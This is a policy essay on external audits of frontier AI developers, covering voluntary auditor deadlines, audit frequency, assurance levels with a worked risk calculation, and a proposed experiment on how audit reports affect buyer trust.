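Governments are beginning to expect outside audits from the largest AI developers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

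A company could therefore meet the December deadline before it is clear what standards its auditor should apply. Stanciuc noted in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Until such standards exist, readers who learn that a company has hired an outside auditor know only that it has signed a contract, and should wait for the findings before trusting it more.

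Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Having a voluntary audit can be a good sign, because careful companies may be more likely to get one. But once every large developer must be audited, readers can use only the findings to tell the good companies from the bad.

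Yearly audits may also be too slow to keep up with new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 two months apart. At that pace, a company would release about six versions between audits. An annual audit suits policies, staffing and security, which change more slowly, but tests of abilities and behaviour need to follow each important release.

### Grades of assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors do enough work to state that a company's figures are fair. For limited assurance, they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest the figures are wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

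Levels like these could help readers decide how much a clean report is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious flaw before the audit, and *d* the chance that the audit would find it. If the auditor raises no false alarms, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose *p* is 30%.

| Audit | Chance of finding a flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
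|---|---|---|
| Brief | 20% | 26% |
| Thorough | 80% | 8% |

The brief audit should barely change a reader's estimate of the risk. But someone who sees only "audited, no serious flaws found" can't tell which row applies, and may treat a 26% risk as if it were 8%.

Grading can also mislead readers, who may take the level of assurance as a rating of the model. An auditor might conclude after the most thorough kind of audit that a model is dangerous, and a safe model might get only a brief audit. Computer security has had this problem for decades. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels for how rigorously an evaluator examined a product. Windows 2000 reached level four in 2002 and continued to need security patches.

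The names of the levels would also matter, as the name "Gold" does in the Agent Name Service. A plain description would be safer, such as "two-week test of the September version, no access to training records, one serious flaw found". It would put the finding next to the depth and date of the check, so a company couldn't advertise a high level of assurance without also showing the result. But buyers couldn't compare such descriptions as quickly as numbers.

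An experiment could show whether grading helps. Researchers could plant flaws in some of a set of AI systems, have auditors examine the whole set, and show corporate buyers the reports that found no serious flaws. One group would see only the finding, a second would also see a level from one to four, and a third would see the finding with a sentence about what the audit could have missed. Each buyer would estimate the chance that the system still had a serious flaw. Because the researchers would know where the planted flaws were, they could directly measure how much each group overtrusted the systems.
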